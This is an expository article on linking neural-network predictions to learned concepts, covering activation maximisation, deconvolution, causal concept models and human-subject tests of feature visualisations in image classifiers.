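# Linking a neural network's predictions to its learned concepts: activation maximisation, deconvolution and causal concept models

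## What does it take to link a prediction to a learned concept?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of machine learning research that explains the output of a neural network in terms of properties a person can name, such as "head" or "striped". A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. Because nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, engineers can confirm that it classifies photographs correctly without knowing which properties of the photographs its answers depend on. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

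Three families of methods address this problem. Activation maximisation, also known as feature visualisation, synthesises an input that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. Deconvolution takes one real image and traces a response inside the network back to the pixels that produced it. A causal concept model treats learned concepts as variables and predicts how the output changes when someone alters them. Most evidence about all three comes from image classifiers.

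### From pixels to a score

A pedestrian detector is a network that takes a photograph and returns the probability that it contains a pedestrian. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018) studies networks of this kind. The network receives the photograph as a grid of numbers giving each pixel's brightness in red, green and blue. A convolutional network processes this grid in a series of steps, called layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard operations these layers perform.

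The basic component is the filter, a small grid of weights. The network places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products. For example, a 3×3 filter might have weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in its middle column and 1 in its right column. The sum is 3 over a patch with a dark left column (pixel value 0) and a bright right column (pixel value 1). It is 0 over a patch of even brightness, and −3 if the dark and bright columns are swapped. This filter responds to vertical edges with the bright side on the right.

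Next, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets negative values to zero, so the −3 becomes 0. The results across all positions form a feature map, a grid showing where in the image the filter responded. Many layers then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map. This shrinks the map and discards the exact position of the edge. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network had 96 filters, so it produced 96 feature maps, each 55 by 55 after pooling.

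Filters in the next layer take these feature maps as input instead of pixels, so they can respond to combinations of edges. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the second layer responded to corners and colour boundaries, the third to textures, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. A late layer of the pedestrian detector might contain filters that respond to heads, feet or the outline of a standing body. A "unit" here means whatever part of the network a researcher wants to explain, often a single neuron or one filter's feature map. Its "activation" is the number it outputs for a given input.

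The final layers combine all the feature maps into one score $S_c$ for each class $c$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

If "pedestrian" scores 3 and "no pedestrian" scores 1, the detector returns a pedestrian probability of about 88%.

Training sets the network's weights. People label photographs, and a loss function measures how far the network's probabilities are from the labels. The computer then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. Several explanation methods use the same calculus, but hold the weights fixed and treat the pixels as the variables.

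### Concepts nobody labelled

The pedestrian detector is trained only on labels for whether a pedestrian is present. If one of its units responds to heads, it learned to do so without labels for heads. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported early evidence that this happens. They trained a network on 2.4 million images with labels for 205 kinds of scene and no labels for objects. Crowd workers looked at the 60 image segments that most strongly activated each unit and named the common theme. Many units in the last convolutional layer responded to particular objects. The scene network had more such units than a network of the same design trained on ImageNet, which has object labels.

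Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming step with *Network Dissection*, which matches units to image regions that people have already labelled. For each unit $k$, the method marks the regions $M_k$ where the activation is in the top 0.5% of the unit's values. It compares them with the regions $L_c$ labelled with concept $c$, and divides the overlap by the combined area, summed over the images:

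$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this "intersection over union" exceeds 0.04. Freiesleben finds that threshold surprisingly low and notes that even the best examples in the paper overlap by only about 30%. But low overlap does not always mean poor detection. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found an "airplane" unit with an overlap score of only 9% in a scene classifier that had no airplane label. A simple threshold on the unit's activation still separated airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%). A firmer limitation is that Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has put in the labelled set.

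*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) proposes an undemanding account of what it means for a network to have learned a concept, such as that of an airplane. On this account, a concept is a kind of ability and does not require consciousness or mental states. One part of the ability is sorting instances, which means that activation patterns differ between things that fall under the concept and things that do not. The other part is capturing some of the concept's relations to other concepts, for instance that cats have fur and four legs. Even on this account, people must judge what to call the concept. Räz points out that where people see a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Similarly, a "head" unit might respond to any dark, round shape above a vertical one.

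Freiesleben's definition is more demanding. Part of a model represents a learned concept only if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Network Dissection, like activation maximisation, supplies evidence only about activation. (Whether single neurons are the right parts to examine is a separate dispute.)

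### Three questions about one prediction

Suppose the detector gives an 88% probability that a photograph of a woman crossing a street contains a pedestrian, and someone explains that it recognised a pedestrian "because it saw a head". Harradon and colleagues use this sentence to show that such an explanation implies the probability of detecting a pedestrian would have been different without the head. To support the explanation, a researcher needs to know what the supposed head unit responds to in general, what activated it in this photograph, and whether the prediction would change if the concept were absent.

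Researchers use activation maximisation to find out what the unit responds to in general. They start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the unit's activation. If heads appear, they can hypothesise that the unit responds to heads. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on the technique, argues that synthesising images separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Street photographs that excite the unit may all contain both heads and lamp posts, but lamp posts should appear in an image built from noise only if they raise the activation.

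In deconvolution, researchers pass the photograph through the network, pick one activation, set the others in that layer to zero, and run the layers in reverse back to the pixels. The result resembles a fragment of the photograph, perhaps the woman's hair and the curve of her shoulder. It is specific to this photograph because the reverse pass reuses the positions where max pooling found the largest values.

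A causal concept model is built to predict what a network would output without a given concept. Researchers extract concepts from the network's activations, switch some of them off, and record what happens to the output. They then fit the model to these records and use it to estimate the effect of concepts such as a head, an outline or a pair of feet.

These methods also differ in scope. A global explanation describes a unit or a network across all inputs, while a local explanation concerns a single input. Activation maximisation is global and deconvolution is local. A causal concept model can be either, because researchers can average its effects over a dataset or calculate them for one photograph. The most familiar local explanation is the heatmap, or saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presents a version that shades each pixel by how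 strongly a small change to it would affect the class score.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why knowing which part of an image mattered is not enough to identify the concept behind a prediction. When a network estimated age from three photographs of faces, the heatmap highlighted the eyes in each. Concept relevance propagation, which separates the contributions of different concepts, pointed to large irises in the child, more visible white of the eye in the younger adult, and wrinkles in the person over 60. Global methods, by contrast, show which concepts are available to a network but not which ones it used in a given case.

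### Observation and intervention

Observing the network can answer the other two questions, but not the one about absence. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, half of them with a pedestrian, and a detector that is always right and whose output depends only on a unit for body outlines. The network also contains a unit for feet, which has no effect on the output. If someone sets this unit to zero in every photograph, or forces it on, the detector still outputs "pedestrian" 500 times. Yet the feet unit would look very important to someone who only observed the network, because it is active in 400 of the 500 pedestrian photographs and in 20 of the others. The detector outputs "pedestrian" in 95% of cases when the unit is active (400 of 420) and in 17% when it is inactive (100 of 580).

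The notation for this distinction comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. $P(\text{pedestrian} \mid \text{feet}=1)$ is the probability of the output among cases where the feet unit happens to be active, here 95%. $P(\text{pedestrian} \mid do(\text{feet}=1))$ is the probability when someone sets the unit to 1, here 50%. The $do$ marks an intervention, which cuts the link between the variable and its usual causes, here the contents of the photograph, and leaves the rest of the system as it was. Ablation is the intervention that removes a unit or concept, usually by setting it to zero.

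In *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023) phrase Pearl's levels of explanation as the questions "What if I see?", "What if I do?" and "What if I had done?". The last is hard to answer in medicine, because a patient cannot both take and not take a drug. But a researcher can run the same photograph through a network twice, changing a single unit the second time, and compare the results.

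The feet example is invented, but Harradon and colleagues found something close to it in a real pedestrian network. They measured each concept's average effect on the output probability. A concept that appeared to identify feet had an effect of about 0.0007, compared with 0.097 for one that appeared to trace a person's outline. On one photograph, the outline's effect was 0.13. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a bird classifier. "Has red plumage" could activate on every image of a cardinal while the prediction depends on "has crest", so an explanation that cites the plumage would look right every time.

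Zeiler and Fergus found a similar mismatch when they slid a grey square over test images and recorded the effects. In an image with several objects, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to people's faces, but the probability of the correct class fell when the square covered the dog. In another image, the strongest map responded to the text on a car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A deconvolution of the strongest activation would have shown what activated that map, which a reader could easily have mistaken for the reason for the classification. However, because the square removes everything in a region at once, it can test whether a prediction depends on that region but not whether it depends on a particular concept.

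Ablation experiments, which remove units from a network, show that a unit's selectivity for a class can be a poor guide to its importance. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), removing many of the units that responded selectively to one class had minimal impact. For small networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and impact was only 0.095. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) partly explains this result by measuring accuracy on individual classes. Removing a unit barely changed accuracy averaged over all classes, but removing the five most informative units for a class cut accuracy on that class by about 28%, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

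Bau and colleagues (2020) found that the four units whose removal most damaged the recognition of ski resorts were ones that Network Dissection had matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance. Accuracy over all scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Researchers can therefore miss a real effect if they measure the wrong output, and to learn whether a head unit matters to the pedestrian detector, for example, they need to measure the pedestrian score.

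The other two questions still matter when intervention is possible. In a recent overview, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) treat visualisation as a source of hypotheses and intervention as the test of them. Harradon and colleagues explain why the hypotheses are needed. Saying that a certain neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian may be technically correct, but it is of little use to someone who does not know what the neuron responds to. Their causal model could rank its concepts by effect without naming them. To learn that one was "feet" and another "outline", they had to look at where each concept was active in an image and at the other images that produced the most similar patterns.

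## How does activation maximisation work?

To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher can search a dataset for the images that excite it most, but it may be unclear which features of those images matter. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give the example of a neuron that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, which could be responding to the mower or to the grass. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out that the search need not be limited to existing images. They treated the pixels as unknowns, calculated an image that excites the unit as much as possible, and called the technique "activation maximization".

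### The objective and the loop

Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let $a(x)$ be the unit's activation when the network receives that image. The method looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where "arg max" means the $x$ that makes the expression in brackets largest. $R(x)$ is a regulariser, a function that takes high values for images the researcher wants to avoid, such as very bright or very noisy ones. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the regulariser counts against the activation. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

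For units beyond the first layer there is usually no formula that gives $x^*$ directly, so the computer approaches it by gradient ascent:

1. Choose a starting image. Erhan and colleagues used random pixel values between 0 and 1. Simonyan and colleagues started with every value at zero and added the average training image to the final result.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
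3. Run the backward pass, which is the gradient calculation from training carried all the way back to the pixels.
4. Move every pixel a small distance in the direction that raises the objective: $x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x [a(x) - \lambda R(x)]$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. Apply any further constraint, such as rescaling the image to a fixed overall brightness.
6. Return to step 2 until the activation has almost stopped rising, or for a set number of rounds. Erhan and colleagues used the first rule. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, always ran 1,000 rounds.

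### Two units worked by hand

Suppose a unit receives two pixels and has weights 3 and 4 and no bias (a constant that many units add to their sum). Its activation is $a(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, and its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the loop moves to (0.3, 0.4), where the activation is 2.5, and then to (0.6, 0.8), where it is 5. After 100 steps it reaches (30, 40), where the activation is 250. If $x$ is unconstrained, the activation grows without limit and has no maximum.

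Erhan and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the image after every step so that its length, $\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots}$, matched the average length of the images in the dataset. Suppose the length in the example has to be 1 and the search starts from (1, 0), where the activation is 3. One step leads to (1.3, 0.4), which rescales to about (0.96, 0.29) and gives an activation of 4.0. The next two steps raise the activation to 4.6 and 4.8, and the search settles at (0.6, 0.8), where it is 5. This point is the weight vector (3, 4) divided by its length. So the best image for a first-layer unit is a rescaled copy of its filter, which a researcher could display without any search. The method becomes useful in deeper layers, where a unit's weights apply to other units' outputs and do not form a picture.

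A penalty on length has a similar effect. With $R(x) = \|x\|^2$, the solution is $(3, 4)/(2\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda$ to 2.5 gives (0.6, 0.8) again, while 0.25 gives (6, 8), which is the same pattern at ten times the contrast.

If the input's length is still fixed at 1, a unit that outputs the larger of its two inputs, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, as max pooling does, is most active for two patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A search that starts at (0.2, 0.1) finds only the first. Because $x_1$ is larger, the gradient is (1, 0), so each step raises only $x_1$. Rescaling keeps the ratio between the inputs the same, so $x_2$ shrinks relative to $x_1$ with every step, and the search ends at (1, 0). We can't tell from this result that (0, 1) excites the unit equally, though a search starting at (0.1, 0.2) would have found that pattern instead. Averaging the two patterns doesn't help, because the average, (0.5,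 0.5), gives an activation of only 0.5.

To see whether real units behave like this, Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts per unit, using networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12×12-pixel patches of natural images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because a third-layer unit's response could have many separate peaks. But with 20×20 patches, the search no longer converged on a single answer. They suspected the method had worked on the smaller images because those were so simple.

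Later work on larger networks found many units that respond to more than one pattern. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, whose optimised image contained eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimised several images at once and added a "diversity term" to the objective, which penalises images for having similar combinations of filters that respond together. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur. Real photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. However, the diversity term can also add features, such as eyes, that have nothing to do with the unit.

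### Choosing what to maximise

Activation maximisation can target any number that the network computes, and the choice of target affects the image. A researcher can maximise one neuron, which responds to one position in the image, or a channel, which is one filter's entire feature map. Each copy of the pattern raises the channel's total activation, wherever it appears in the image. *Feature Visualization* used channels for most of its pictures. The target can also be a direction, a weighted combination of several neurons. In one example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black and white mosaic.

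DeepDream, a program that Google released in 2015, maximises the sum of the squares of all the activations in a layer, usually starting from a photograph instead of noise. The gradient of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the gradient of $a$, so the loop pushes a unit with an activation of 3 three times as hard as a unit with an activation of 1. It therefore exaggerates whatever the layer has already detected. If a cloud weakly excites units that respond to dogs, a dog gradually appears in the cloud. This made DeepDream popular for producing art, but the image mixes the effects of many units, so it is a poor way to learn what any one of them detects.

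To visualise a class, researchers can maximise either its score $S_c$ or the probability $P_c$ that softmax computes from all the scores. The pedestrian detector's scores of 3 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "no pedestrian" gave a probability of 88%. Raising the first score to 5 increases the probability to 98%, but so does lowering the second to −1. An image that maximises the probability may therefore show evidence against the other classes. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score for this reason, and found that maximising the probability gave less clear images. *Feature Visualization* reports the same preference but suggests another possible explanation, that softmax simply makes the search harder.

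### Why the search produces noise

Simonyan and colleagues were the first to apply the method to classifiers trained on ImageNet. Their version of the dataset had 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They used only the penalty on length, and their images showed recognisable features of each class, with several views of the object mixed together. But a search with so little constraint tends to return high-frequency noise, in which values change sharply from one pixel to the next. The unit responds strongly to this noise, although it looks like static to a person.

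One reason is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If the activation changes by an average of 0.01 for each unit change in a value, then shifting every value by 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the activation by about 15. Each change is too small to see, and together the changes need not form any shape. Training does little to prevent this because it adjusts the network's responses to photographs and leaves its responses to static largely untested. The same weakness is exploited by adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer.

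The network's structure also adds noise. Many layers move their filters two pixels at a time to save computation. If a filter is three pixels wide, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the pixels between fall under only one. The backward pass adds up the contributions from each position, so the gradient tends to be larger at alternate pixels, and a checkerboard pattern builds up in the image. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the explanation, but says nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

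### Penalties, random shifts and Fourier coordinates

Noise consists of sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, so one remedy is a total-variation penalty, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbours. For a row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 it equals 3, and for 0, 0, 1, 1 it equals 1. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. Both remedies also weaken real edges, such as the one in the second example. A bilateral filter reduces this problem by blurring within regions while preserving the boundaries between them. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several regularisers and obtained clearer images than earlier work.

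Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still produce a high activation after these changes keep growing. For example, a filter with weights −1, 1, −1, 1 has an activation of 2 on the row 0, 1, 0, 1, but −2 when the stripes shift by one pixel, so the average is zero. Coarser patterns lose much less activation. At each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

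The article also changed the variables that the search adjusts. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped waves, from broad bands of light and dark to stripes a couple of pixels wide. The search can adjust the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, and the waves are rescaled so that fine stripes change slowly. For example, take two neighbouring pixels, $x_1 = s + 0.1d$ and $x_2 = s - 0.1d$, where $s$ is their shared brightness and $d$ controls the contrast between them. Suppose the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, and the step size is 0.1. Gradient ascent on the pixels brightens the first by 0.3 and darkens the second by 0.1. Ascent on $s$ and $d$ brightens both by about 0.2.

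The objective and its maxima are the same in both cases, but the search follows a different path, so it can reach a different peak when the objective has many. *Feature Visualization* does not establish whether the change of variables only speeds up the search or also acts as a hidden regulariser. It reports that the resulting images looked much better, especially when the change was combined with the random shifts.

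### Searching with a learned image generator

Nguyen and colleagues went further and restricted the search to images that a second network could produce. This generator, $G$, takes a list of numbers called a code, $y$, and turns it into an image that resembles a photograph. The search leaves both networks unchanged and adjusts the code:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; \big[a(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\|\big]$$

The backward pass runs from the unit to the image and then through the generator to the code. The resulting images looked far more like photographs than those from earlier methods. But using a generator creates a new problem, because a realistic feature might come from the generator rather than the unit.

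Nguyen and colleagues tested for this by training three classifiers on 2,000 classes each. Half of the classes contained ordinary photographs, and the other half contained photographs that were cut into quarters and rearranged for the first classifier, given swapped colour channels for the second, and blurred for the third. With the same generator, the class units for altered photographs produced images of cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail, while the units for ordinary photographs mostly did not. The images therefore reflected what the classifiers had learned.

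A related test examined classes whose generated images showed patches of texture instead of a whole object. Only 4% of the training photographs of Irish terriers showed the dog in a standard pose, compared with 49% for the brambling, a small bird whose generated images usually looked complete. When the researchers put the standard-pose terrier photographs into a separate class and trained a new network, the image generated for that class's unit showed a whole terrier standing.

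These tests support the method where the generator suits the classifier. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, an eight-layer network. Its images were worse for GoogLeNet, which has a different design, and worse still for ResNet, which is also much deeper. Nguyen and colleagues chose settings such as the step size and the number of steps by judging which images looked best. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was, so image quality cannot show how well the search has maximised the activation.

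*Feature Visualization* places all these remedies on a spectrum from a search with no regulariser, which returns noise, to a search through real photographs. Remedies nearer the photograph end give more realistic images but bring back the original problem with the lawn mower and the grass, because features that merely tend to occur together can appear together in the image.

### MACO: fixing the strength of each wave

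By 2023, methods without a learned generator still worked poorly on large modern networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) examined images that the Fourier method had produced for a vision transformer. They found that the fine stripes were much stronger in these images than in ImageNet photographs, a problem they had not seen in older networks.

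Their method, MACO, prevents this directly. Each wave in a Fourier transform has a magnitude, which is the strength of its stripes, and a phase, which is their position. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of natural images and lets the search adjust only the phases. An image is then

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels, $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes and $\varphi$ holds the phases. The search can slide the stripes until they combine into an eye or a wing, but it cannot strengthen the fine ones. Fel and colleagues chose to leave the phases free because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly from phase. The method needs no $\lambda$, and it uses just two random changes to the image, cropping and added noise. It also makes parts of the final image transparent where the gradients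 stayed small during the search.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and an older method that optimises pixels directly on three scores, using 500 images of ImageNet classes. The plausibility score measures how far an image's activations inside a network are from those of real photographs of its class. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of photographs. Lower scores are better for both. The transferability score is the percentage of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class.

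| Network being explained | Plausibility: MACO / Fourier / pixels | FID: MACO / Fourier / pixels | Transferability across six classifiers: MACO / Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1473 / 1815 / 1866 | 231 / 250 / 247 | 64–96% / 25–61% |
| ViT | 1097 / 1817 / 1920 | 242 / 258 / 269 | 48–84% / 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 1248 / 1837 / 1933 | 313 / 318 / 346 | 82–97% / 20–64% |

MACO did better on every measure, although its advantage in FID was small. A further experiment on FlexiViT shows a trade-off between realism and class score. The full method produced an average class score of 5.12 and an FID of 211. Without the transparency, cropping and added noise, the class score rose to 11.7 and the FID worsened to 325. Fel and colleagues also warn that a realistic image may not be a good explanation. If a network relies on a feature that is rare in natural images, fixing the magnitudes could hide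 it. Testing whether the images help people predict what a unit will do requires experiments with human participants.

### VITAL: matching the activations of real photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match activations to those of reference images instead of maximising them. They start with about 50 reference images, which are either random training photographs of a class or the image patches that most activate a hidden unit. They then search for a new image that produces a similar distribution of activations in several layers of the network.

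VITAL compares the distributions of activations in the generated and reference images by sorting the activations in each channel. Suppose the generated image produces activations of 2, 9 and 4 at three positions, while the reference images produce 1, 3 and 5 on average after sorting. VITAL pairs the smallest value with the smallest and so on, which gives targets of 1, 5 and 3. The mean squared difference is (1 + 16 + 1)/3 = 6, and most of it comes from the 9. This discourages extreme activations and excessive repetition of a pattern, since both produce too many high values. For hidden units, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so that grass in the background of bird photographs does not appear in the image for a beak detector.

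To test the images, Görgün and colleagues checked whether the network being explained assigned each one to the intended class, calculated FID, and used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to classify them. They also tested DeepInversion, an earlier method that combines the class score with statistics of the network's activations but does not work on vision transformers. The FID figures below all use ResNet50 activations, so they are comparable across the two networks, but not with those of Fel and colleagues.

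| Method | ResNet50: network's accuracy | FID | CLIP's accuracy | ViT-L-32: network's accuracy | FID | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% | 17.0% | 332 | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% | 24.9% | 281 | 17.5% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% | – | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% | 89.6% | 174 | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% | – | – | 65.8% |

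CLIP recognised VITAL's images of ResNet50 classes almost as often as it recognised real photographs. MACO did much worse in these tests than in the original ones, where outside classifiers recognised at least 82% of its images for a related network, ResNetV2. The two groups used different networks and image sizes, and size alone can have a large effect. When Görgün and colleagues increased the width of MACO's images from 224 to 1,024 pixels, ResNet50's accuracy on them fell from 29.4% to 2.1%.

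They also compared generated images for 90 hidden units with the 50 real images that excited each unit most. One measure, AUC, can be read as the chance that a generated image excites the unit more than one of these real images does. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. So in this test, images from the Fourier method and MACO usually excited the unit less than these real images did, even though both methods are designed to maximise activation.

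VITAL's scores need some caution because the method starts from real photographs of the class. The standard objective for class images does not include the class score. The image depends instead on which photographs researchers choose and how earlier layers respond to them, so it could contain features that the final classification ignores. In one experiment, adding 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set reduced CLIP's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.3% and raised the FID from 59 to 113, yet ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended class. High accuracy on the network being explained is therefore weak evidence that a picture isolates what the class unit responds to. VITAL also has trouble with spatial structure, because sorting discards the position of each activation. Its failures include a distorted Persian cat, and scorpions and water snakes that are not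 clearly visible in images for ViT-L-32.

### Transformers, medical images and text

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token, which it updates in every layer using information from the other tokens. Because it has no convolutional feature maps, Zhu and Cangelosi treat one position in the list as the equivalent of a channel, combine its values across all tokens, and maximise the result. In the transformer ViT-B/16, the images for the first two layers showed dots, lines and stripes, and by the fifth layer the patterns were complex and spread across the image. Its class images were more diffuse than those of three convolutional networks. These are the researchers' own interpretations, and they do not show whether the transformer's features are less distinct or the method is less suited to transformers.

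Activation maximisation has worked less well on medical images. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, concludes that simple activation maximisation is not enough to give visual insight into networks that classify medical scans, and finds that a network's accuracy can rise while its optimised images become harder to interpret.

Text is harder still because it is discrete. Changing a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.51 produces another valid image, so the search can proceed in small steps, but no word lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". A language model converts each word or part of a word into a vector, and gradient ascent can adjust that vector, but it will usually stop at a point that matches no word. Suppose "cat" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1), and the unit has the weights 3 and 4 from the first example. The search ends at (0.6, 0.8) with an activation of 5, while the nearest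 word, "dog", gives only 4. In a deep network, switching to the nearest word can reduce the activation much more. A computer can't test every possibility either, since a vocabulary of 50,000 items allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten. Researchers can instead swap one word at a time, using the gradient to suggest which swaps to try. The remedies for noise are also hard to apply to text, because there is no obvious way to blur a sentence.

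### From an optimised image to a prediction

When the target is a class score, the optimised image is a kind of prototype, showing a combination of features that the network scores highly for that class. If the image for "lawn mower" contains grass, that is evidence that grass raises the score, provided the grass did not come from a generator or from reference photographs. The image does not show how much grass contributed to the classification of a particular photograph, or whether the network would still have recognised that lawn mower on a pavement.

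Activation maximisation can suggest a hypothesis about how a network makes predictions, which can then be tested by intervening on the input. For example, Nguyen and colleagues synthesised videos for a network that classifies human activities and noticed that the frames did not follow one another smoothly. This suggested that the network ignored the order of the frames. To test this, they shuffled the frames of real videos and found that the network's classifications hardly changed.

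When the target is a hidden unit, activation maximisation doesn't even link the picture to a class. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that the group's earlier pictures of neurons left out how those neurons connect to what the network does in practice. This link is missing because the objective includes the unit's activation $a(x)$ but nothing the network computes from it. For example, two pedestrian detectors could have identical units that respond to heads. The first detector adds twice the unit's activation to its pedestrian score, while the second multiplies the activation by 0. Activation maximisation would produce the same picture of a head for both. But if the activation is 5, removing the unit lowers the pedestrian score by 10 in the first detector and has no effect in the second.

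## Do optimised images tell people what a unit detects?

An optimised image that showed people what a unit responds to would be useful even without a link to the network's prediction. For hidden units, researchers judged largely by eye whether the images did this until 2020, when they began running experiments with human participants. The experiments compare optimised images with the photographs in a dataset that excite the unit most. These photographs can be found by running the dataset through the network and sorting by the unit's activation, so a more complicated method should improve on them.

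### Picking the image that excites a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs, one that strongly activated a feature map in GoogLeNet and one that barely activated it, and asked them to pick the first. For reference, people also saw nine images that strongly activated the feature map and nine that activated it least. These reference images were photographs in some trials and optimised images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* in others.

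Without reference images, people did little better than chance (50%). With optimised images, the ten participants were right 82% of the time, so the images carried some information. With photographs, they were right 92% of the time, and they gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average and with more confidence. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that the photographs helped more.

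Photographs led by a wider margin in a second experiment with 23 people, 91% against 72% for optimised images. They also led, by 73% to about 65%, when people saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference. It also made little difference whether the researchers chose feature maps at random or picked ones that looked especially easy to interpret, which weakens the suspicion that published examples make the method look better than it is.

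One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to account for what a network does with natural inputs. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict which photographs will excite a unit, but it is less convincing if the aim is to find out which part of a photograph matters, because people can do this task without knowing which part it is.

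Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task with 767 units from nine networks in a much larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They collected more than 130,000 responses, and 76,000 passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. For every network, photographs helped people more than optimised images did. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old.

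Optimised images also tended to be less helpful for the more accurate classifiers. Some of this decline may come from the method, because researchers had developed most of its settings on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network but could not adjust them all. Optimised images were considerably more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the standard version, though photographs were still far more helpful.

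With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for all nine networks on the easiest version of the task, where the two test images came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. When the researchers used slightly less extreme test images for two of the networks, from the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy with photographs fell sharply and accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance. People had learned something about what activates a unit most strongly, but much less about how it responds to other images.

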